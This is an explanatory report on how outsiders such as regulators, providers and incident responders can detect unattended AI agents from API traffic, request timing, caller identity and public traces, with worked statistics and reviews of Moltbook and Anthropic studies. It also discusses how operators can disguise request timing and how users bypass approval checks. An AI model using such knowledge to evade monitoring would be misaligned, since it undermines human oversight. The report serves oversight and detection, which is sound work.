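# Detecting unattended AI systems from outside: what API traffic, caller identity and public traces reveal

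## What an unattended AI system looks like from outside

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and chooses its own next steps towards a goal. The model typically runs on the servers of a company, called the provider. The software that acts on the model's output usually runs elsewhere and sends repeated requests over the internet to the provider, as well as requests to the websites and services the agent uses. An agent is operating unattended when no person reviews or approves its individual steps, and it can do so for long stretches.

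Several kinds of outsider want to recognise an unattended AI system. Regulators of risky AI uses need to know where agents act with nobody checking them. Responders to an intrusion need to know, as they did in several incidents in 2026, whether a person is steering the intruder's software and who can stop it. If AI developers promise each other, or a government, to limit how much of their own research they leave to agents, someone outside the companies has to be able to check whether they keep that promise.

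An observer has to determine separately whether the traffic is automated, whether anyone is attending to it, and which operator is behind it. Identifying the operator, the person or organisation that set the agent running and is responsible for it, is called attribution. Good evidence on one question can be worthless on another. For example, a perfectly regular series of requests suggests a machine but doesn't show whether anyone is watching it.

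### One task, request by request

Outside software sends requests to a model and receives its replies through a model API (application programming interface). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex CLI, a coding agent from the AI company OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. Each request is an ordinary web request with a credential in its header that ties it to an account. The body has three parts that matter here: instructions on how the model should behave, a list of tools with the required format for calling each one, and the input, which is the conversation so far. Before the user's words in the input, Codex adds a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user before running a command. It also adds a message naming the working folder and the type of command line in use.

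According to *How tool use works*, a documentation page from the AI company Anthropic, the model's reply names a tool and the values to run it with, software outside the model runs the tool, and the result goes back into the conversation. This cycle, called the agent loop, normally repeats until a reply contains no further tool call, though a length limit or a refusal by the model can also end it.

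For example, a developer keeps an invoicing program in a public code repository, and one of its automated tests has begun to fail. She starts an agent and types one sentence asking it to fix the test and publish the correction.

1. The first request carries the instructions, the tool list, the permissions, the folder name and the developer's sentence. The reply is a call to run the tests. The software on her machine runs them and captures the output, which shows a total of 107.99 where the test expects 108.00.
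2. The second request repeats everything in the first and adds the tool call and the test output. The reply is a call to read the file that calculates tax, and the software reads it from the disk.
3. The third request adds the text of that file. The reply is a call to fetch a page of documentation about the rounding function in it. The software downloads the page from the website of the people who maintain the function.
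4. The fourth request adds the page. The reply is a command that changes one line and runs the tests again, and this time they pass.
5. The fifth request adds the passing result. The reply is a command that records the change and uploads it to the public repository. The software logs in to the code-hosting service with the developer's credentials and uploads it.

A sixth request contains the result of the upload, which succeeded. The model replies with a sentence for the developer and no tool call, so the loop stops. The five actions took six requests, which make up one session, the series of requests that belong to a single task.

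Codex deliberately repeats the conversation history in each request. This keeps requests stateless, so the server does not have to store earlier ones, and Bolin accepts that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. If the first request has size *a* and every step adds *b*, then *n* requests add up to *na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2. With invented figures of 10 kilobytes for the first request and 2 for each step, six requests measure 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 kilobytes, so Codex uploads 90 kilobytes in total for a 20-kilobyte conversation. Because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length, and the requests become smaller again.

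When an agent resends the whole history with each request, its uploads can grow step by step over a session, and an observer can see this pattern even without being able to read them. Other agents may not produce it, because OpenAI's API also lets software point to the previous reply instead of resending the history. Because each prompt begins with the entire text of the one before, a provider could also link the requests of one task even if the software attached no label to them.

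### The same five steps from four vantage points

A vantage point is the place from which an observer sees traffic. The table shows what each of four observers sees as the invoicing job runs.

| Step | Provider | Someone on the network path | Website or service | Outsider with public records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | Account, instructions, permissions, folder name, the developer's sentence | An encrypted upload to the provider's address, then a reply | Nothing | Nothing |
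| 2. Read the file | The output of the failing test | A larger upload, then a reply | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. Fetch the documentation | The text of the tax file | A larger upload and a reply, then a connection to the documentation site | One page request, with its time, network address and headers | Nothing |
| 4. Change the line, run the tests | The documentation page | A larger upload and a reply, then a pause while the tests run | Nothing | Nothing |
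| 5. Upload the change | The passing result | A larger upload and a reply, then a connection to the code host | A login to the code host and an upload | The change itself, with a name and a time |

The provider has by far the fullest view. Codex includes its rule about approvals in the prompt, so the provider receives it, and if the user changes the approval setting partway through, the software appends a message with the new rule. But the provider cannot see whether anyone is at the computer. If forty seconds pass between the fourth reply and the fifth request, the developer may have spent them reading the proposed change before allowing it, or the tests may have taken that long to run.

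Providers' records also have gaps. OpenAI offers not to retain some customers' data, and *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) notes that some providers let enterprise customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs. An operator that runs a freely downloadable model on its own hardware has no outside provider to keep records.

An observer on the network path may be an internet company, an employer's network team or the data centre that hosts the agent's software. Encryption hides the account, the prompt and the tool calls from them, but they can still see metadata such as each request's time, size, direction and the addresses it travels between. Bollinger and colleagues point to two such traces, the lookups that turn a provider's name into a network address and the connections that follow. In the invoicing example, the observer also sees the same machine contact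 a documentation site between its third and fourth uploads to the provider. This suggests an unattended system, but a programmer reading the manual while chatting with a model would produce roughly the same pattern.

The documentation site receives only one request from the session, for a single page. The request includes headers, the lines a program sends to identify itself to a server, but contains no information about a failing test. Some agents operate a real browser, clicking and scrolling as a person would, and their requests carry the browser's headers.

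The visible traffic depends on where the tools run. The invoicing agent fetched its page from the developer's own machine, but Anthropic also offers web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers. There, one customer request may trigger several searches before a reply comes back. The visits then reach websites from Anthropic's servers, and someone watching the developer's network sees no visit, only a longer wait for the reply.

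The code-hosting service has more information about its callers than the documentation site, because uploading a change requires a login. But the login can belong to a person who was away at the time. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved tasks that run on the company's servers on a schedule, on a signal from other software, or in response to an event in a code repository. The changes they upload carry the user's identity on GitHub, the code-hosting service, and their messages in workplace chat also appear under the user's name. By default, the agent may only upload to branches (separate lines of work within a repository) whose names begin with "claude/", but users can lift that restriction. The prefix is a decent sign that an agent did the work, but it doesn't show whether anyone was supervising.

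Four of the five steps leave no trace in public records. The fifth leaves a changed line, a name and a time, and only because this developer works in a public repository. Bollinger and colleagues sort the traces of agents into open, semi-open and closed tiers. Anyone can collect open traces. Semi-open traces require access to a platform or a network, and closed traces require internal access, legal process or physical presence at the machine. Open traces contain the least detail and closed traces the most.

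### Automated, unattended and self-directed

Traffic is automated when software sends the requests without a person triggering each one. It is unattended when nobody reviews or approves the steps as they happen. A system is self-directed when the model, rather than a programmer or user, picks those steps. In practice, a system can easily have one or two of these properties without the rest, but people often treat them as one because the typical worrying case has all three.

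*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly distinguishes autonomy from agency. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A developer can limit agency by giving the agent fewer tools. In the paper's example, an agent that works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised and with only a calculator as a tool, has high autonomy but very little agency.

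**A nightly script** will be miscounted as an unattended agent if an observer counts every source of requests sent on a regular schedule as one. Suppose a scheduler starts a small program at two every morning that sends the day's error messages to a model and emails the summary to a manager. The program calls the model once, and the model makes no choices, so there is no series of steps that anyone could have supervised. The manager reads the summary in the morning, which is all the review the job needs.

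Billing records do not fully separate AI agents from simple scripted calls. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* announced that from 15 June 2026, scripted use of its coding agent, Claude Code, on subscription plans would draw on a separate credit from interactive use. The provider can therefore tell whether a job on such a plan started from a script or in an interactive session. But the same scripted command can launch either a single simple call or a full agent loop with dozens of decisions, and the separate credit covers both.

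**An agent running with approvals switched off** may still have a person watching it. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away, and that some developers chose to bypass the checks. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists a setting that removes nearly all prompts, which the company recommends only for isolated environments. Another setting, auto mode, has a second model review actions in the person's place. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. The developer in the invoicing example might therefore sit at her desk for the whole job and approve none of the five steps.

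Approval settings can misleadingly suggest that a person is present, too. Scripted runs of recent versions start by default in Manual mode, which is designed to ask a person first. If nobody is there, the software refuses any call that needs approval and hasn't been cleared in advance. Even a person who is present may contribute very little, and Feng and colleagues list how to keep users from rubber-stamping an agent's requests as an open problem. Approval settings are evidence of how someone configured the software, but it is harder to determine whether anyone was paying attention.

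One feature of Claude Code comes close to measuring whether a session is unattended. By default, even in its most permissive modes, the terminal version prompts the user before certain drastic deletions, such as deleting the user's home folder, and shows a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the software refuses the command and sends the model instructions on what to do instead, so that an unattended session can continue. After three unanswered prompts, it stops prompting until the user sends a new message. The refusal goes back to the model, so the provider could in principle find it in the session's content. The websites the agent visits would not see it.

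**An agent that picks its own steps while a person watches** is self-directed and attended. Even if the developer reads each command before it runs, the model still chose to look at the tax file and consult the manual. Anthropic's scheduled tasks run with no approval prompts, but the user can open a web page and follow the session live. Opening the page makes an unattended session attended without changing the requests GitHub receives. The provider serves the page, so it could know that someone has it open.

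For this reason, the usual scales of autonomy are of limited help. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything (a different sense of the word from the one above), through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to rate risk, and traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. These levels describe a system's design, but whether the system is unattended depends on whether someone is watching it at the time. The same agent at the highest level is attended while someone reads the log and unattended once that person stops.

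### Who holds which view

Regulators and rival developers usually do not serve the model, sit on the network path or run the website the agent visits. A rival developer that is also a provider can observe its own customers in detail, but not other providers' customers. If it owns a site that another company's agent visits, it receives the single page request from step three.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including in training and testing, is harder to detect from outside. The provider and operator are the same organisation, so the requests need never leave its network. If the task is to improve the company's own code, it may also involve no outside website or public repository. A promise to limit automated AI research would apply to this kind of use.

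Outsiders can therefore either draw inferences from partial traces, which are often as ambiguous as the forty-second pause, or request records from those who hold them, by agreement or under whatever legal powers apply. Whom to ask depends on the question. A provider's logs, where it has kept them, can show that a session was automated, which account paid for it and what the approval rule was. Only the operator's machine could have recorded whether a person read the fourth command before it ran.

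## What the timing of requests can and cannot prove

Each of the four observers in the invoicing example can record when something happened, even where encryption hides the rest. An observer can then calculate the inter-request intervals, the gaps between consecutive requests from the same caller. These gaps can be too short or too even for a person, and activity can continue through the night. These patterns are better evidence that software sent the requests than that nobody was attending to them.

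### Replies that nobody had time to read

Suppose a model returns 1,500 words and the next request in the session arrives two seconds later. At an assumed 240 words a minute, the reply would take 1,500/240 = 6.25 minutes to read. Reading it in two seconds would require 45,000 words a minute, so nobody read the whole reply before the next request went out.

Many programs display a reply while the model is still writing it, so reading time should be counted from the first word. If this reply took 30 seconds to write, a reader had 32 seconds in all, enough for 128 words but still too little for the whole reply. The short gap therefore shows only that no one had read the reply in full when the software acted on it. The developer may have set the task herself, may be watching the text appear, ready to stop it, and may read all of it that evening.

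The argument also holds only if the second request follows from the first reply. If one account runs several sessions at once, the quick request may belong to another task. Linking requests takes work even for a provider. The coding-agent logs used in *SMetric* (2026), a study of how to schedule such traffic, had no session identifiers, so the researchers had to reconstruct them.

Agents usually write short replies. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.7 million requests from two weeks on a large commercial agent platform. The median reply was 188 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is about 140 words, or 35 seconds of reading, and someone who only has to approve a one-line command needs far less time. A single five-second gap after a short reply therefore proves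 little. The timing of a whole session is stronger evidence. Two hundred replies of 140 words come to 28,000 words, which take nearly two hours to read, so if the session lasted twenty minutes, nobody read it all as it happened.

A long gap between requests does not prove that a person is involved. *TraceLab* (2026) examined sessions of two coding agents. In the Claude sessions, 70% of tool calls finished in under a second, while those lasting more than a minute made up 4.9% of calls and 92% of the time spent on tools. In some of these slow calls the agent asks the user a question, but in others it hands work to a second agent, and either can take minutes.

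Zheng and colleagues could tell such waits apart because the platform logs which tool the model called. The median wait was 47 seconds after a question to the user and 1.4 seconds after a handover to a second agent. About 7% of each kind lasted more than five minutes, compared with 0.7% of the waits for an ordinary command. But commands made up 52.2% of all tool calls, and questions to the user only 0.4%. If those shares hold for the waits, a silence of more than five minutes was about thirteen times as likely to follow a command as a question to the user. An outsider who assumed that every such silence was a person thinking would usually be wrong, although some waits after commands may include the time a person took to approve the command.

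### Clockwork, and why agents seldom look like it

A regular timer produces almost evenly spaced requests. The usual measure of evenness is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Four invented intervals of 1,795, 1,803, 1,800 and 1,802 seconds have a mean of 1,800 and a standard deviation of about 3, so the coefficient is about 0.002. Hardly anyone starts a task every half hour to within a few seconds, so a schedule almost certainly triggered these requests. For comparison, requests that arrive independently at a constant average rate, known as a Poisson stream, have a coefficient of 1, because their intervals follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

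Requests from an agent loop are unevenly spaced because each one goes out when the previous tool finishes, and a tool may take a fraction of a second to read a file or several minutes to run a set of tests. A hypothetical loop with intervals of 2, 3, 1, 2, 90, 4, 2 and 1 seconds has a mean of 13 seconds, a standard deviation of 29 seconds and a coefficient of variation of 2.2, with no person involved. Real tools are about as uneven. *AgentServeSim* (2026) timed a coding agent's tools on benchmark problems and found a mean of 1.09 seconds and a median of 0.20 seconds, with one call in a hundred taking 18.6 seconds or more.

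The result therefore depends heavily on which events the observer counts. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every 1,800 seconds and sends five requests, five seconds apart. The intervals between wake-ups have a coefficient of zero. The requests have four gaps of 5 seconds for every gap of 1,780, which gives a mean of 360, a standard deviation of 710 and a coefficient just under 2, so the perfectly regular agent looks more erratic than chance. An observer who cannot tell where one session ends and the next begins may well end up counting requests.

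Researchers were using timing to find automated accounts long before language models could carry out tasks on their own. *Detecting and Analyzing Automated Activity on Twitter* (Zhang and Paxson, 2011) presents a test that uses only the public timestamps of an account's tweets. Work on Yahoo! chat used the entropy rate, which measures how hard it is to predict the next event from the ones before it, because measurements showed that people behaved in more complex ways than chat bots. The entropy rate picks up patterns that the coefficient of variation misses. If gaps alternate between 5 and 60 seconds, the coefficient is 0.85, fairly close to that of random traffic, but the entropy rate is zero because each gap determines the next.

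This work tried to establish whether software was doing the posting, which was an easier task because a chat bot on a timer is simpler than an agent waiting for its tools. Even then, *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* described a middle group of "cyborgs", accounts in which a person and a program share the work. Most of the hard cases with agents also involve a person and a program sharing the work.

### Moltbook: can irregular posting reveal a person?

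Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and gave researchers a large public record of when agents posted. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the user's machine and wakes the agent on a timer called the "heartbeat". Owners could also tell an agent to post at once, and a security flaw let people post as any agent. Posts about machine consciousness and a crustacean religion made headlines, so it mattered whether agents had produced them on their own.

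In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the intervals between posts to judge whether accounts ran on their own or were influenced by people. Li reasoned that an agent left to its heartbeat schedule should post evenly, and that a person prompting it at odd moments should break the rhythm. Li collected 226,938 posts from fourteen days and calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Accounts below 0.5 counted as self-running and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this rule, 15.3% of the accounts were self-running, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral themes that Li traced had started with a clearly self-running account.

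A low coefficient of variation is convincing evidence that an agent is running unattended, but a high one doesn't show that a person is involved. OpenClaw agents decide each time they wake whether to post. If an agent wakes on an exact timer and posts at random with probability *p*, the intervals between its posts have a coefficient of √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and one that posts a tenth of the time scores 0.95, so both fall outside Li's self-running category even though no one has intervened. Posting several times in one waking can push the coefficient above 1.

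Li acknowledges having no record of which posts a person had prompted, and used a shutdown of the site as a substitute. After the security flaw came to light, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, by Li's account, and came back with every agent's login reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that human-run accounts returned first.

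There are several reasons to doubt it. An account that posted before the shutdown and again soon after has one very long interval. Ten intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 give a coefficient of 1.5, so an account posting on a perfect timer would be classed as human-influenced. Li describes dropping intervals of less than a second but does not mention adjusting for the shutdown, so the check may partly have detected the shutdown itself. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that the self-running accounts returned before the human operators, which is the reverse of the main claim. The paper's start and end times for the shutdown, on 31 January and 3 February, are nearly 68 hours apart. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) used a separate collection of Moltbook data and counted 7,899 posts on 2 February, when the site was down according to Li's dates. Li does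 warn that errors may remain in the study, which was finished in under three weeks.

Li also compared the timing labels with other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language and the kind of Twitter account that owned the agent, and found no association. Li concludes that timing and content capture different aspects of human influence. The result would fit equally well if irregular timing didn't measure human influence at all.

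In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) followed the site for 40 days and found obviously automated accounts at the irregular end of the range. Of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of that period, 99 had a coefficient above 0.7. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The researchers counted comments as well as posts, so their coefficients are not directly comparable with Li's, and their sample consists of the most prolific accounts. They also had no labels and identified automation by speed alone, but that speed is enough to show that a high coefficient doesn't require a person.

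They also pooled 545,833 intervals and compared them with a Poisson stream, the pattern they would expect if agents watched the feed and decided independently about each post. The fit was poor, with about 26% of intervals shorter than a second and long silences between the bursts. Pooling accounts that work at different speeds would be enough to cause a poor fit, so the sub-second gaps are better evidence of automation.

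*Autoreflection* (2026) applies the argument from speed to one account, Dominus, which on the site's first night posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, although someone could have written the text earlier and had software post it. The paper also concedes that the timing of Dominus's first post about its own consciousness does not prove automation.

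Even a correct label of "self-running" would not show how much a person had decided in advance. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the configuration files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, posting rules and personality, and that an owner can set one up to spread spam. Researchers know how their own agents run, and even these can be only partly self-running. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a timer woke each agent every 20 minutes. That schedule allowed 504 sessions a week, but each agent completed about 400, and the researchers restarted some by hand when server or rate limits interfered. The agents chose and wrote their posts without anyone's approval, but a person occasionally decided when they ran.

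### Day and night

People sleep, so requests that people trigger should thin out at night. The standard check is a chi-squared test. Suppose an account sends 480 requests in a day. If they were spread evenly, there would be *E* = 20 an hour. The test takes the observed number *O* for each hour, calculates (*O* − *E*)²/*E* and adds up the 24 results. If the account sends 48 requests in each of ten working hours and none in the other fourteen, each working hour contributes 28²/20 = 39.2 and each idle hour 20²/20 = 20, for a total of 672. If requests were independent and equally likely to arrive in any hour, the total would exceed about 35 only one time in twenty, so this account clearly does not send its requests evenly.

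The test assumes that requests are independent, but one task produces a burst of requests, and once the first is sent the others are bound to follow. Suppose each working hour's 48 requests came from a single session, so that the account started ten sessions that day. If those sessions had begun at random hours, with no daily rhythm, the statistic would have averaged 48 × 23 = 1,104, well above 672. Counting only session starts removes this inflation, but the statistic then drops to 14, far below the threshold.

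An observer can get stronger evidence by specifying the working hours before looking at the data. If ten sessions started at random times each day, all ten would fall within a given ten-hour window only about once in 6,300 days. A few weeks of session starts could therefore establish a daily rhythm quite firmly, if the observer can tell when sessions begin.

Price and colleagues ran the test on Moltbook and got a statistic of 23,807 for 20,040 posts. Six hours of the day contained 54.8% of the posts, and the two busiest began at 15:00 and 16:00 UTC, mid-morning on the east coast of the United States. This pattern could reflect American owners at their desks, but one or two busy afternoons (UTC) could also explain much of it, because more than a third of those posts came on a single day and the median account was active for only two and a half minutes. Price and colleagues make no claim about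 which accounts had people behind them.

Akamai, which carries traffic for many websites and sells protection against bots, looked for the same daily rhythm in the programs that AI companies send to websites. Lester (2025), in *AI Pulse*, separates fetchers, which collect a page to answer a user's question, from crawlers, which gather pages in bulk for training or for a search index. He expected fetcher traffic to fall while users slept and crawler traffic to stay steady. OpenAI's ChatGPT fetcher slowed down during the local night in most regions, and so did the one from the search company Perplexity. The crawlers showed no daily pattern, but neither did Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, which Lester accepts partly refutes his hypothesis.

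Lester suggests that Claude-User may be less driven by users than the other fetchers, but this is a guess, because Akamai had no independent record of who or what triggered each visit. The bots were labelled fetchers or crawlers by their purpose, so the labels don't show whether their traffic followed users, which was the question being tested. The post has charts of regional traffic but no statistical test. It is also a year old, and the use of agents has grown a great deal since. A rhythm in the combined traffic of millions of users shows, at most, that people start much of it. A website owner cannot use it to tell whether a person was waiting for a particular page.

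### Logs that record who started the task

Zheng and colleagues studied a platform that records whether a user or an automatic trigger began each task, information the Moltbook and Akamai studies lacked. Users started 64.2% of tasks and automatic triggers 35.8%. The user-started tasks rose and fell with the working day, while the automatically triggered ones were spread much more evenly around the clock. Of the recurring tasks, 88.3% were in groups that typically repeated at intervals of half an hour or less. Checked against these records, the arguments from sleep and from schedules both work reasonably well as ways to tell how a task began.

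Request times are much weaker evidence of whether anyone stayed after a task began. Zheng and colleagues stress that both user-started and automatically triggered tasks may continue without a person. The longest 1% of user-started tasks lasted at least 24.5 minutes, compared with 5.1 minutes for automatically triggered tasks, and the largest 1% involved at least 39 requests, compared with 16. Some of that time may have been spent waiting for the user. Even so, a test that treats daytime activity as human would count many of the longest machine-driven runs on the platform as human, because a person started them during office hours.

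A single gap between requests is a poor indicator of whether a user or an automatic process is behind them. The median time from the start of one request to the start of the next was 17 seconds where a user's message was involved and 8 seconds in automatic tool loops, so a cut-off at 17 seconds would misclassify half of the user messages as automatic. Where one task continued from another, the median pause was about one second, whether a user or an automatic trigger had started the second task. One second is too short for someone to read a result and type a new instruction, so the "user" label probably includes messages that people had queued up or that software sent for them. The two kinds of task differ in their rare long pauses: the longest 1% lasted more than 25 minutes before user-started tasks, but only more than 22 seconds before automatic ones. An observer would need hundreds of gaps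 from the same caller to use this difference.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports a sharper contrast, with a median gap near zero in agent sessions and 2 to 5 seconds in human-interactive traffic. But the 2-to-5-second figure is for Poisson workloads, in which requests arrive at random, and it is much too short for one person to have read a typical reply. It is not a sound basis for a threshold separating attended from unattended sessions.

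Other published records of production traffic answer only parts of the question. Zheng and colleagues describe two earlier ones, BurstGPT and ServeGen, as studies of when requests arrive, how long they take and how clients differ, which providers need to know to plan capacity. The logs used for *SMetric* record whether a human or the agent triggered each request, but they cover only two peak hours on one morning in May 2026, so they cannot show a daily rhythm. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 24 hours of three deployed applications, including a coding agent with 35,037 sessions. Those sessions were idle far longer than they were working, partly because users were thinking or had yet to approve something.

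Even a company that runs the whole service may lack a record of where each user turn begins. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) uses data from four Microsoft 365 products, collected in the summer of 2026. Its analysis depends on knowing where turns begin, because a pause between turns means something different from a pause inside the agent's loop. Two of the products kept a usable count of turns. In the third the field was empty, and the fourth logged tool runs and session events instead of calls to the model. Outside observers have the same timestamps but none of these fields.

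### From a good test to a list of suspects

Even if someone built an accurate timing test, most of the accounts it flagged could be attended if unattended accounts are rare. Suppose a large provider runs the test on one million accounts, 1% of which operate unattended, and the test catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then flags 9,500 of the 10,000 unattended accounts and 19,800 of the 990,000 attended ones, so only about 32% of its 29,300 flags are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is *bd*/(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of unattended accounts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate.

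The starting share *b* matters as much as the quality of the test. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, 35.8% of tasks began automatically. If a test for such tasks had the same invented error rates, 96% of its flags would be right. A regulator looking for agents among ordinary chat customers faces the situation in the original example, while one inspecting a service built for agents faces something closer to Zheng's platform. Reducing false alarms also helps. If the test wrongly flagged one attended account in a thousand, about 91% of the flags in the original example would be right.

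Researchers cannot estimate the real error rates from the Moltbook data, because that requires accounts whose supervision is already known, and neither Li nor Zerhoudi and colleagues had any. The platform labels used by Zheng and colleagues would allow researchers to estimate error rates in judging how a task started, but not in judging whether a person then kept watch.

Combining timing tests helps less than it would if their mistakes didn't overlap. If a second test had the same error rates as the first but independent mistakes, 96% of the accounts flagged by both would be unattended. But the nightly script that emails a summary to a manager can be flagged by all three tests, even though it makes no choices for anyone to supervise. It runs at regular intervals, runs while people sleep and may send its next request faster than anyone could read the last reply. Operators can also disguise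 the timing of their requests, and those with something to hide have the most reason to, so the 5% of unattended accounts that a test misses are unlikely to be a random sample.

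## What model providers find in their own API records

Operators can disguise the timing of their requests, but a provider also receives the content. If a provider still cannot tell whether anyone is supervising an agent, a website or network company is usually even less able to. But other organizations can know more about the effects of an agent's actions. For example, a stock exchange knows whether a trade went through, while the provider may see only the model's instruction to make it.

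### Anthropic's study of agents on its own service

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from the public API, where thousands of customers run agents they designed, and from Claude Code, which Anthropic builds.

For the API, the researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude, the company's own model, rate each one. Claude read the call with the customer's instructions and the conversation so far, scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and judged whether a person was involved. A higher autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be operating more independently rather than following explicit instructions. Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are better for comparing calls than for judging any single one. The researchers grouped similar calls, averaged the scores in each group and dropped any group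 with too few calls or customers.

One of the most autonomous groups, with a score of 8.0, consisted of routine system checks during timed "heartbeat" wake-ups of the kind OpenClaw agents use. A provider can therefore recognise some scheduled agents from the text of a single request, without measuring the intervals between requests. Another group, with a score of 7.7, involved trading cryptocurrency for profit. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests.

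Claude rated 73% of the calls as having a person in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. When Anthropic checked ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person, but it sometimes found one where there was none. This can happen when a transcript contains a person's words only because the agent is moderating them. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds on human involvement.

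These figures are upper bounds only on the human involvement visible in a request. Anthropic also warns that a customer may review an agent's work afterwards in a system it cannot see, which would raise the true figure for human involvement. "In the loop in some way" is also a much looser standard than reviewing each step. The remaining 27% of calls are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for unattended operation.

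The sample also counts calls, so agents that make more calls weigh more heavily. Suppose one unattended agent makes 300 calls and 100 attended assistants make three each. Half the calls then come from the unattended agent, though it is only one of 101 agents. A regulator can't learn from a sample of calls how many operators leave their agents unattended.

Claude Code's records contain whole sessions, so Anthropic could measure the length of each turn, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed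 as well as better models. Anthropic suggests the later dip may reflect an influx of new users, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

These figures cover only interactive sessions, not scripted runs, where a person is least likely to be at the keyboard, so they probably understate how long Claude Code runs unattended. They could also overstate it, because someone may watch a 45-minute turn from start to finish.

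Two of the study's measures relate more closely to supervision. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. An interruption shows that someone was present at that moment, but a lack of interruptions doesn't show that nobody was watching, because a person who is satisfied with the work has no reason to interrupt.

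At the time of the study, automatic approval reflected a user's decision. Auto mode is now the default, so researchers could infer little about users' choices from the same measurement.

The questions Claude asks may be a more useful test of whether anyone is present. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Someone was probably there if a sensible answer arrives within a minute, but probably not if the question waits until morning. Anthropic reports how often the questions occur but not how long the answers took.

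The study also includes data on internal deployment, which is public only because Anthropic chose to release it. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Those sessions are also interactive, so the larger sample still leaves out scripted runs. Anthropic says that in its tool for this kind of research, Claude answers a fixed list of questions about each sampled conversation, while ordinary code counts things such as the number of human messages.

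Operators can export usage records from Claude Code, which allows an independent comparison. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines such records with productivity data from GitHub and finds that the longest 0.1% of runs last more than an hour. Jellyfish samples different users and measures from one human input to the next, which may include time after the agent has stopped. Its result still agrees with Anthropic's finding that very long runs are rare.

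### Why the API requests did not add up to sessions

Anthropic could not measure turn lengths or interruption rates for its API customers because it had "no reliable way" to link their requests into sessions. This is surprising because agents commonly resend the conversation with every request, and Claude read this history when it rated the sampled calls.

The history records the order of events but generally not their times. A provider could learn from the fifth request of the invoicing job alone that the tests ran after the model changed a line, but not that forty seconds passed. To work that out, it needs the arrival times of both requests and has to know that they came from the same session. A random sample of single calls will rarely contain two from the same session.

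With the full logs, a provider could match requests by their overlapping text. This fails when software shortens the history, or when one agent hands a job to another with a fresh prompt. It can also link unrelated requests, because thousands of people using the same product may send identical opening instructions. A method that works for one well-understood agent may therefore fail across the different agents that thousands of customers design.

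Some newer features of Anthropic's API, introduced to stop rivals from copying Claude's reasoning, could also make it easier to link requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Claude returns a "thinking signature", a reference that the API uses in later requests to look up the reasoning behind an earlier reply. A request that contains a signature is evidently connected to that reply, although the link is imperfect because some customers copied signatures between sessions. With the model Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began preventing new API accounts from altering the text that precedes Claude's reasoning, which should keep more histories intact.

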